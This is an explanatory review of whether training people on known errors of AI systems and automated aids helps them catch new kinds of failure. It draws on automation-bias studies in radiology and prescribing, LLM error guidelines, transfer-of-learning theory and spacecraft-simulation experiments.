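# Does training on known AI failures help people catch new kinds of AI failure?

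## What failure-case training is and what would count as transfer

In failure-case training, people see or experience cases where an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or an older automated aid, was wrong. It aims to help them notice the system's mistakes and avoid acting on them. For example, a radiologist may go through X-rays on which software marked a tumour that was not there, or a student may read a list of problems that a chatbot tends to get wrong. Such training can only use errors that somebody has already found, and later errors may be of other kinds, especially when the software changes or hospitals use it on different patients. Psychologists call it transfer when training improves performance on something it did not include. Here, transfer would mean that people who studied known errors also became better at catching unfamiliar ones.

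### The errors that the training should prevent

An experiment on mammograms gives an idea of the harm when people miss an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced. The inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8%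 when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced.

These numbers compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from the correct suggestions helping. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than clinical systems make, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work. Experienced readers also aren't always misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which the AI had marked some harmless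 vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23.3% with them, while very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way.

People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system gave no alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing tasks on a simulated hospital system, and each task contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed the danger in 49.1% of tasks without alert software, and in 77.8% when the software was running but failed to flag the danger. False alarms led them to leave out a safe medicine in 64.3% of tasks, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally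 wrong and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference, but this general warning included no example of a failure. Every student received the warning, so its effect is unknown, but students still made many errors despite it.

Omission errors matter as much in image reading. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes on those images with the AI.

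Researchers use "complacency" partly to mean checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that the poor monitoring must lead to failures in performance. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. A complacent reader can miss a type of failure they know well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to favour what the machine suggests. Failure-case training assumes, contrary to this review, that training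 can reduce these problems.

### Forms of the training

Failure-case training has some basis in the way AI systems err. A tired pathologist may overlook almost anything, but *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* says that an AI's errors can be systematic and recur across similar cases. Trainers can then group these errors into failure types, by shared cause, visible pattern or system function, and teach people those types.

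The simplest form of failure-case training uses a library of past errors. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes using a public collection of real cases in which AI did harm in the classroom. The motive was that developers repeat one another's failures. For example, Microsoft's chatbot picked up hate speech from users in 2016, and a South Korean start-up's chatbot used offensive language about minorities in 2020. In radiology, *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) presents an illustrated set of errors that a commercial AI made on real chest X-rays. Past errors can also be taught without a written library. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a scheme in which senior residents present selected reading errors to junior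 residents, though those errors are the doctors' own rather than an AI's.

A second form of training puts the errors into practice sessions. The trainee works with the system or a mock-up, and the instructor plants wrong outputs among the right ones, so the trainee is actually misled, unlike someone reading case reports. Planting errors can be easy. Lyell and colleagues controlled which alerts appeared in their prescribing software, although they used it to measure errors and not to train anyone. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues propose an "AI sandbox" in which readers could learn from the software's mistakes before using it on patients.

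Written descriptions of a model's weak spots are the most compact form of failure-case training. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce them for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers run the model on a set of questions and separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An automatic method then describes what the wrong ones have in common, and each description becomes a guideline such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". Users learn the guidelines and practise on sample questions, and researchers measure the result in a user study.

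Not every pattern is worth a guideline, and Stringham and colleagues use two quantities to choose. Let *G* be the group of questions that fit the pattern, *W* the questions the model got wrong and *C* those it got right. Then:

coverage = (number of questions in both *G* and *W*) ÷ (number in *W*)

error ratio = (number in both *G* and *W*) ÷ (number in both *G* and *C*)

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio measures how strongly the pattern predicts errors. A ratio of 0.5 means the model gets one in three of the questions that fit the pattern wrong. A pattern as vague as "complex problem solving" may have high coverage and still be useless, because it also includes many questions that the model answers correctly.

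Stringham and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.5 to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, five groups met the cut-off, together covering 37.6% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, only one group did, covering 11.2%. Even if a user learnt that one pattern perfectly, almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors would still fall outside it. The exact shares depend on the cut-off and the labels, but as long as the groups cover less than half of the errors, training on them will leave out most of what a user has to catch.

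### An invented example: the chest X-ray readers

Suppose a hospital buys an AI that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, such as nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) and fluid around the lungs. Before the software goes into use, the people who read the X-rays take a course on two of its known errors, with a dozen examples of each. It sometimes marks the shadow of a nipple as a nodule, and sometimes the edge of the shoulder blade. Some months later they meet a third kind of error, either because the supplier has updated the software or because they have moved to another hospital that uses it.

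The hospital and its course are fictitious, but the two errors are real. They come from the collection of Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, in which an independent radiologist re-examined the software's false alarms. *Navigating the Spectrum* points out that a false nodule can send a patient for a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation, and that a falsely identified collapsed lung can, in the worst case, lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube.

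What it would mean for the course to help with the third error depends on how far that error lies from the first two.

| Distance from the course | What the reader meets | In the chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| New case of a taught type | The same failure type in another patient | Another nipple shadow marked as a nodule |
| Near transfer | A novel failure with a related cause | A blood vessel seen end-on and marked as a nodule |
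| Far transfer | A novel failure with a different cause, or in a different function of the system | An underexposed image read as fluid around the lungs; a real tumour left unmarked |

Success in the first row shows that readers learnt the lesson and can apply it to fresh images, which is useful but isn't evidence that they can catch new kinds of failure. In the second row, the error still comes from normal anatomy that looks like a nodule, so readers who have understood that idea can use it. The idea doesn't help in the third row. The false fluid comes from how the picture was taken, and the unmarked tumour is an omission error. A course made up entirely of false alarms might even make omission errors more likely if readers come to think that the software marks too much.

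Whether a failure counts as new depends on how narrowly the failure types are defined. If "harmless shadow marked as nodule" is a single type, a blood vessel marked as a nodule is only a new case of a type already taught, but if each anatomical structure is its own type, it is a new type of failure. Researchers need to define the types before the test, because redefining them afterwards can make the same result count as either transfer or mere retention.

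### Changed data, changed models and new patients

Three events outside the classroom commonly bring unfamiliar errors, and none of them corresponds neatly to one distance.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build an AI and the data it now receives. The system usually keeps making confident predictions, with no sign that the data has changed. Challen and colleagues cite an eye-scan AI that worked on images from one make of scanner but not another, and a model for predicting kidney injury that gave more false alarms as the condition became rarer. The scanner problem could present users with an unfamiliar kind of error, but the kidney model produced more of an error its users could already have studied, so that case belongs in the first row of the table. A study that changes the data therefore may not test new kinds of failure.

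A new patient population is a common source of distribution shift. Challen and colleagues expected that an AI trained on clinic photographs of skin lesions suspicious enough to biopsy might do worse at screening the general public, whose lesions look different and carry a different risk. In the chest X-ray example, the software might mark old scars as nodules at a hospital with many former tuberculosis patients, and catching that error would require near transfer.

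After a model update, the AI may err on different cases even if the patients and the machines stay the same. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo had five teachable patterns, while GPT-4o had one. Some of the old lessons may then do harm. If the new chest X-ray software no longer confuses nipples with nodules, a reader who still dismisses every mark in that area will eventually dismiss a cancer. Updates may change the broad kinds of failure less than the specific ones. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations into eight broad kinds, then replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the mix of kinds seemed stable. Training on broad kinds of failure might therefore stay useful after an update that makes a list of specific weak spots obsolete, but Potts and Sudhof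 did not test this because they trained nobody.

### A study that would answer the question

The most direct test would randomly assign people to failure-case training or to a control session of equal length without failure cases, and give both groups the same AI outputs to judge. Without the untrained group, a good score on new failures may reflect only general skill, and a bad score may hide a real benefit. Sánchez notes the lack of an untrained group in a trial where all the physicians had taken an AI course.

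The test should contain taught failures as well as novel ones. Otherwise, if the trained group does no better on novel failures, the researcher can't tell whether the training failed to transfer or taught nothing. The test should also include omission errors, where the software fails to mark something, because a reader who has learnt to question the software's marks may not have learnt to search the places it left blank.

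Most of the outputs in a test have to be correct. If 20 of 200 outputs are wrong, a reader who rejects all 200 has a perfect catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that a person notices and does not follow) but has also rejected 180 correct answers. A researcher who counted only the errors caught could not tell this blanket distrust from far transfer. The participants' task also matters. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may rightly sense that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone, so they asked users to predict whether the model would fail and scored that prediction separately from the final answer.

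The last condition is that participants should get no feedback before the first novel failure, because learning about one unfamiliar error is itself failure-case training, and the control group would get it too. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues focused on the first failure after a run of correct performance and compared the effects of wrong and missing advice. This method avoids contamination from earlier failures, but it yields only one first-failure observation per participant.

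With such a study in hand, the overall benefit of the training would follow from three numbers. Write *c* for the coverage of the taught types, and write the two gains as the trained group's catch rate minus the untrained group's:

overall gain = *c* × (gain on taught failures) + (1 − *c*) × (gain on novel failures)

In a hypothetical example, untrained chest X-ray readers catch 40% of the software's errors of every type, while trained readers catch 70% of the taught types and 45% of the novel ones. If the two taught types make up 40% of all the software's errors, training raises the overall catch rate by 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 percentage points, 12 of which come from the taught types. If an update then cuts the taught types' share to 10%, the gain falls to 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 points, 4.5 of which come from transfer. Without transfer, the gain would have fallen from 12 points to 3.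 Measuring real catch rates requires a study that meets all of the conditions above, and few studies do.

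## What a trainee could learn from failures, in theory

People who study an AI system's past errors may learn to trust it less, to recognise certain errors, or to check its outputs more often and more skilfully. Any of these changes could help them catch more of the failures they were taught, so a test containing only those failures can't show which changes occurred. The changes should produce different results on novel failures.

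### Distrust, pattern recognition and verification

Distrust carries over easily to new kinds of failure because it doesn't depend on what the error looks like. A chest X-ray reader who concludes from the course that the software is poor will overrule it more often, whether it is right or wrong. A course that taught only distrust should therefore raise both the catch rate on new kinds of failure and the number of correct outputs that readers reject.

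Pattern recognition helps only with the patterns taught. A reader who has learnt what a nipple shadow looks like should catch more nipple shadows but no other errors. The increase in rejected correct outputs is smaller, because it is mostly limited to outputs that resemble a taught error, such as a real nodule that lies behind the nipple.

Verification means checking the system's output against independent information before acting on it. For example, the reader might compare the image with last year's, or study it before switching on the software's marks. The steps are the same whatever caused the error, so verification should also help with novel failures if the reader has something independent to check against. But it takes time, and it requires both the habit of looking at last year's image and the skill to interpret it correctly.

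The skill may not help on the hardest cases. In an online experiment with 200 people, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*) found that explanations of an AI's inner workings reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. For the most difficult decisions, explanations might even have increased overreliance. An old X-ray could still help where an explanation does not, because it is information independent of the AI. But a reader who can't tell whether there is a nodule on this year's image may be just as unsure about last year's.

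### Separating better judgement from blanket distrust

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to choose one of them. Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in the reader, and wrong outputs arouse more on average than correct ones. Suppose also that suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve within each group, that the two curves have the same width, and that the reader overrides the AI whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

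Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The response criterion (*λ*) is how far the threshold lies above the average for correct outputs. Both use the curves' standard deviation as their unit, and researchers can estimate them from the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reader overrides:

*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

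*λ* = −z(wrong-override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers.

| Invented reader | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | *d′* | *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After learning only distrust | 64% | 15% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| After learning to tell errors apart | 64% | 5% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

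Both kinds of training raise the catch rate by 24 points, but the distrustful reader has only lowered the threshold for overriding the software and is no better than before at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If the software produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong, this reader catches 24 more errors but also overrides 90 more correct outputs, because the override rate on the 900 correct outputs rises from 5% to 15%. The distrustful reader still does less harm than the untrained one if a missed error does more than 3.75 times as much harm as a wrong override. However, a hospital could get the same result without any failure cases by telling its readers to be more suspicious.

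To find out what a course taught, researchers should therefore estimate sensitivity (*d′*) separately for taught and novel failures. Pattern recognition should raise it only for taught failures, verification should raise it for both, and distrust should raise it for neither. These estimates need many judgements, so in a design like that of Wickens and colleagues, where each participant encounters only one first failure, researchers can compare groups but can't calculate an individual's sensitivity to novel failures.

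### Trust in one function or in the whole system

How far distrust spreads depends on how finely people distinguish between a system's functions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines, calls this functional specificity. A reader with high functional specificity might distrust the software's nodule marks and still rely on its fluid marks. When functional specificity is low, trust reflects the capabilities of the whole system, so an error in one function lowers trust in all of them.

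Lee and See distinguish functional specificity from two other properties of trust, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's performance produces only a small change in trust. They argue that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity can reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

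High functional specificity can be a disadvantage for catching novel failures. A reader who distrusts only the functions that failed in the course has no reason to doubt the function where a new error appears. A reader with low functional specificity will be wary of that function, but equally wary of functions where the software is excellent. Temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows changes in the system's capability over time, might help. A reader who knows that an update has made past performance a less reliable guide can check more outputs for a few weeks, without knowing which error to look for.

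People's trust in AI seems to have fairly low functional specificity, meaning that it varies little between an AI's functions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about one function carried over to another. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. After each of ten trials per task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

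Participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some distrust therefore spread to unrelated functions, but more than half of the difference disappeared. Within a task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, requires. So a few failure cases may change beliefs less than they should.

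Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational benchmark, which is debatable because an assistant that can't check grammar may well be bad at planning a trip. Participants also chose whether to hand over a question before they saw the AI's answer, so they had no chance to spot a wrong answer and reject it. The experiment therefore measured their willingness to rely on the assistant.

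### Shared elements and general principles

Psychologists have argued about how learning transfers since Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published their experiments in 1901. In one, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and improved much less on other shapes than on rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

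This account predicts some near transfer of error patterns, such as from nipple shadows to blood vessels seen end-on, but almost no far transfer. It predicts wider transfer for verification, because comparing an image with last year's is the same procedure for every kind of error and is therefore a shared element.

Another theory is that people can learn a general principle from examples and apply it to cases that look very different. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in the early 1980s. Students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can use the same approach and aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but most students didn't use the story until the experimenters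 hinted that it might help. In later experiments, students who compared two such stories and described what the stories had in common applied the idea to the tumour problem more often.

A dozen nipple shadows may therefore teach only what nipple shadows look like. If trainees compare them with the shoulder-blade errors and identify what the two have in common, they might learn that the software mistakes normal anatomy for disease. A broader principle, such as that the software can misread images that are unusual in content or in how they were taken, would also cover the underexposed image. But the broader the principle, the less it helps the reader decide where to look, and one as broad as "the AI can be wrong" covers every new failure without helping the reader find any of them.

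Knowing how the software works could give trainees principles that are both broad and useful. Lee and See distinguish information about an automated system's performance from information about its process, or how it operates, and argue that people who understand the process can estimate the performance. Failure cases by themselves show only performance. A trainee who also learns that the software judges each image without the patient's earlier ones could predict that it will have trouble with old scars, even if the course included no such cases.

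The hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments also matters for how researchers test transfer. Participants in a laboratory study usually know they are there to judge an AI, and this may work as a hint to use what they have just learnt. A doctor on a night shift six months later gets no such reminder. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) includes such differences in a taxonomy of nine dimensions along which transfer can be near or far. Some concern what people learn, including whether they must remember to use it unprompted, and others concern the context, such as the subject, the place and the time that has passed. A test with an unfamiliar error ten minutes after the course may therefore be far transfer in the cause of the error but near transfer in time and place.

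Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer would be misguided, because studies differ on so many dimensions at once. This may explain why experts disagree so widely about how common transfer is. Detterman (1993) argued that people don't transfer what they learn in one situation to another, while *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites others who find transfer everywhere once they know where to look. Neither view gives a hospital a number for predicting how its readers will respond to a new error.

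### What an update does to the catch rate

Even with no forgetting, a trainee's overall catch rate can change, because it depends on which errors the system makes. Let *c* be the coverage of the taught types, as before, and let h_taught and h_novel be the trainee's catch rates on taught and novel failures. Then:

overall catch rate = *c* × h_taught + (1 − *c*) × h_novel

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chest X-ray software makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 70 of them of types the reader was trained on. The reader catches 80% of those 70 errors and 30% of the novel ones. An update then removes 60 of the errors the reader was trained to catch, leaving 10 of those and 30 novel ones.

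| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Taught failures (caught) | 70 (56) | 10 (8) |
| Novel failures (caught) | 30 (9) | 30 (9) |
| Coverage | 70% | 25% |
| Overall catch rate | 65% | 42.5% |
| Missed errors | 35 | 23 |

The catch rate falls from 65% to 42.5% even though the reader has forgotten nothing. Patients are probably safer, because the number of missed errors falls from 35 to 23. A hospital that tracked only the catch rate might blame its readers or the course for a drop that happened because the supplier improved the software. The number of missed errors can also be misleading if the remaining errors are more dangerous than the ones the update removed.

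The update also makes the reader's overrides less likely to be right. If the reader wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs both before and after the update, there are 45 wrong overrides before it and 48 after. So 65 of the reader's 110 overrides (59%) are right before the update, but only 17 of 65 (26%) are right after it. A level of distrust that suited the old software may therefore be excessive for the new version.

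These figures describe one trained reader. Researchers who also have an untrained group can express how far the gain from training spreads as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (gain on novel failures) ÷ (gain on taught failures)

A ratio of 0 means that training helped people catch only the taught types of failure, while a ratio of 1 means that it helped just as much with novel ones. In the earlier hypothetical, where training added 30 points on taught failures and 5 on novel ones, the ratio was about 0.17. The ratio can be negative if trainees look so hard for the taught errors that they miss more of the others than before.

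With the ratio written as *r*, the earlier formula for the overall gain becomes:

overall gain = (gain on taught failures) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*]

Transfer therefore matters most when coverage is low. Stringham and colleagues found coverage of 11.2% for GPT-4o's one teachable pattern. At that coverage, the average gain across all errors would be only 11% of the gain on taught errors if there were no transfer, and 56% if the transfer ratio were 0.5.

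Trainees can produce a high ratio by distrusting AI output as readily as by verifying it, so researchers need to check that sensitivity also rose. The ratio is also unreliable when the gain on taught failures is small. A course that adds 2 points to both catch rates has a ratio of 1 but has taught almost nothing, so researchers should always report both gains with the ratio.

### How people extrapolate from an error they have seen

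Whether trainees catch a new kind of failure may depend on where they expect the AI to fail next. Several experiments have measured these expectations, but none tested whether people then caught more errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people infer from one answer how an LLM will do on other questions, which they call the human generalization function. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard LLM benchmarks.

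For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, the two questions usually seemed related. The researchers trained a small language model on the survey answers to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect beliefs about arithmetic. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a correct one. People thus seem to learn more from errors than from successes, but mainly about similar-looking questions.

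An AI's errors may not follow those similarities. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. Vafa and colleagues also compared eight LLMs with predictions of what people would expect from them. GPT-4 matched these expectations best when users relied on the AI whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, but worst when they required 99% confidence, although the differences at that level were small. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The way people draw inferences may have changed less, but each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate, whereas a course would show many.

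Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe one such habit, which they call human projection. When a person fails an easy question, others reasonably conclude that the person is weak at the subject, while failing a hard question reveals much less. Dreyfuss and Raux proposed that people judge AI the same way, because they base their sense of how hard a task is for the AI partly on how hard it is for humans.

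They tested the idea with 414 mathematics questions from international school tests, using adults recruited online to measure how hard each question was for humans. A version of ChatGPT from August 2023 answered over 82% of the questions correctly, and a question's difficulty for humans barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right. Other participants then predicted the performance of either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person. Projection distorted their beliefs about ChatGPT, and a further experiment showed that it could lead people to make poor choices about when to use the AI. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parenting advice, potential users lost more trust after uninformative answers that were less similar to what a human would say than after equally uninformative answers that were more similar.

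Projection could lead trainees to draw the wrong lesson from failure cases and trust the software too little or too much. If the software marks a nipple shadow as a nodule, an error any trained reader can see, trainees may conclude that it is bad at everything. If it misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, they may excuse the error and go on assuming that the software handles easy images well. They would then not expect a new kind of failure on an easy image.

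Whether an AI made an error may affect people's judgment of it more than how easy the task was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to detect people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when a human would have spotted the person easily.

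Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how an AI tool's errors affect what people will pay to use it. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

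This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who studied beliefs as well as choices. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences in bids of about five cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

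An average bid also can't show whether participants learnt the pattern of errors. Someone who had learnt that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and the low and high bids could cancel out. Anthis and colleagues suggest a follow-up that makes some error patterns harder to notice and gives some participants an explicit description of the pattern. That study would be closer to failure-case training, especially if the new diagrams also included errors that didn't fit the description.

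## Experiments with failures of automated aids

The most direct tests of transfer come from experiments with automated aids that predate today's AI. In studies published from 2006 onwards, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology exposed participants to one kind of failure in training, then measured how closely they checked a function that had not failed. The researchers measured this directly by logging what each participant looked at before accepting the aid's advice. The groups were small and the aid followed a script, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot or a radiology system.

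### The simulated spacecraft

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm and names the fault, and in most versions it also lists the steps for dealing with it. The participant has to make sure that the right repair order goes out and that the affected subsystem recovers. At the same time, the participant has two smaller tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appears.

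AFIRA's alarm function can miss a fault, which may lead to an omission error, and its diagnostic function can name the wrong fault, which may lead to a commission error. Participants can catch both failures by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes, none of which depend on AFIRA. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds, so the computer's log records what they checked and when.

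Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how people respond the first time an automated aid gives a wrong diagnosis. They taught 56 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand. Then 42 of the students used one of three versions of an aid called AFIRA, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Between 36% and 50% of the students using each version followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis before acting on it. Of the 14 students who worked without AFIRA, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis probably had the skill to find the fault themselves.

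### Wrong diagnoses in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported the first of the training experiments in 2006. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained two groups to use AFIRA, a diagnostic aid. One group saw AFIRA give false diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that failures might occur. In the test that followed, the group that had seen false diagnoses checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly. The test measured this improvement on the same type of failure that the training had shown.

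An exploratory analysis found that, when AFIRA showed no alarm, the group that had seen false diagnoses checked the spacecraft's readings no more than the control group did. The students seemed to have learnt to doubt AFIRA's diagnoses, but not the absence of an alarm. This only hints that the training failed to transfer, because the analysis measured how often people checked the readings, not how often they caught faults that AFIRA had missed.

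A 2008 journal article from the same group describes a very similar experiment with 24 people. Exposure to rare failures in training again reduced complacency, though the researchers cautioned that it might not remove it completely. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the false diagnosis. That would be five people, too few for a useful comparison of error rates with and without failure training. The two reports are so alike that they may describe the same experiment, and it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

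### Missed faults in training

Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. On another day they practised with AFIRA for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. AFIRA detected all ten for half of the students and missed two for the other half. After each 20 minutes of practice, the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected, so nobody could overlook AFIRA's failures. Both groups also heard that AFIRA might fail and that they should cross-check it.

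The 100-minute test had 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last. Some students had already experienced misses in training, but the false diagnosis was a new kind of failure in a different function.

| Measure in the test | Experienced misses in training | Received only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute with no alarm showing (first nine faults) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
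| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis (first nine faults) | No significant difference (60% on average) | No significant difference (60% on average) |
| Followed the false diagnosis | Almost equal (74% overall) | Almost equal (74% overall) |

The training clearly helped students notice the first fault that the aid missed. The percentages fit two of 11 students overlooking the fault in the group that had experienced misses, and eight of 10 in the group that had not. The second group should have had 12 members, so Bahner and colleagues seem to have left two people out of the count. Even if both had noticed the fault, eight of 12 students would have overlooked it, which is still a far larger share than two of 11.

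By the second missed fault, the advantage had almost disappeared, because the students who had received only the warning had improved. They had now experienced one missed fault themselves, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had learned from two failures in training. In a hospital, however, a failure that staff learn from on the job may also harm a patient.

The equal rates of following the false diagnosis suggest that the training did not transfer, but they aren't a clean test because both groups had already met misses by then, two in the warning group and four in the other. Those misses were a kind of failure-case training, so they could have hidden a benefit from the practice session. The first nine faults provide better evidence, because the warning group had not yet met any failure. During those faults, the students who had experienced misses did not verify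 AFIRA's diagnoses significantly more than the others.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a null result in 23 people is weak evidence by itself. The training raised monitoring between alarms by about 0.9 standard deviations, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. If the training had raised the checking of diagnoses by as much, an experiment with groups of 11 and 12 would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the difference would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations. Given how much the students varied, that is roughly a third of the relevant readings, such as one group checking 43% of them and the other 77%.

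The experiment therefore makes a very large effect on the untaught function unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one and is too small to give a useful estimate of the transfer ratio. Bahner and colleagues also analysed the two functions separately, and finding a significant effect on only one doesn't establish that the effects differ. Their conclusion that the benefit is specific to the failure is more believable because the 2006 experiment found the same pattern in the opposite direction.

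Differences between individual students also suggest that they judged AFIRA's alarms and its diagnoses separately. Those who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But they had not monitored the readings more closely between alarms, and students who followed the false diagnosis were no more likely than the others to miss the fault that raised no alarm. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link between the two errors.

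### A second wrong diagnosis

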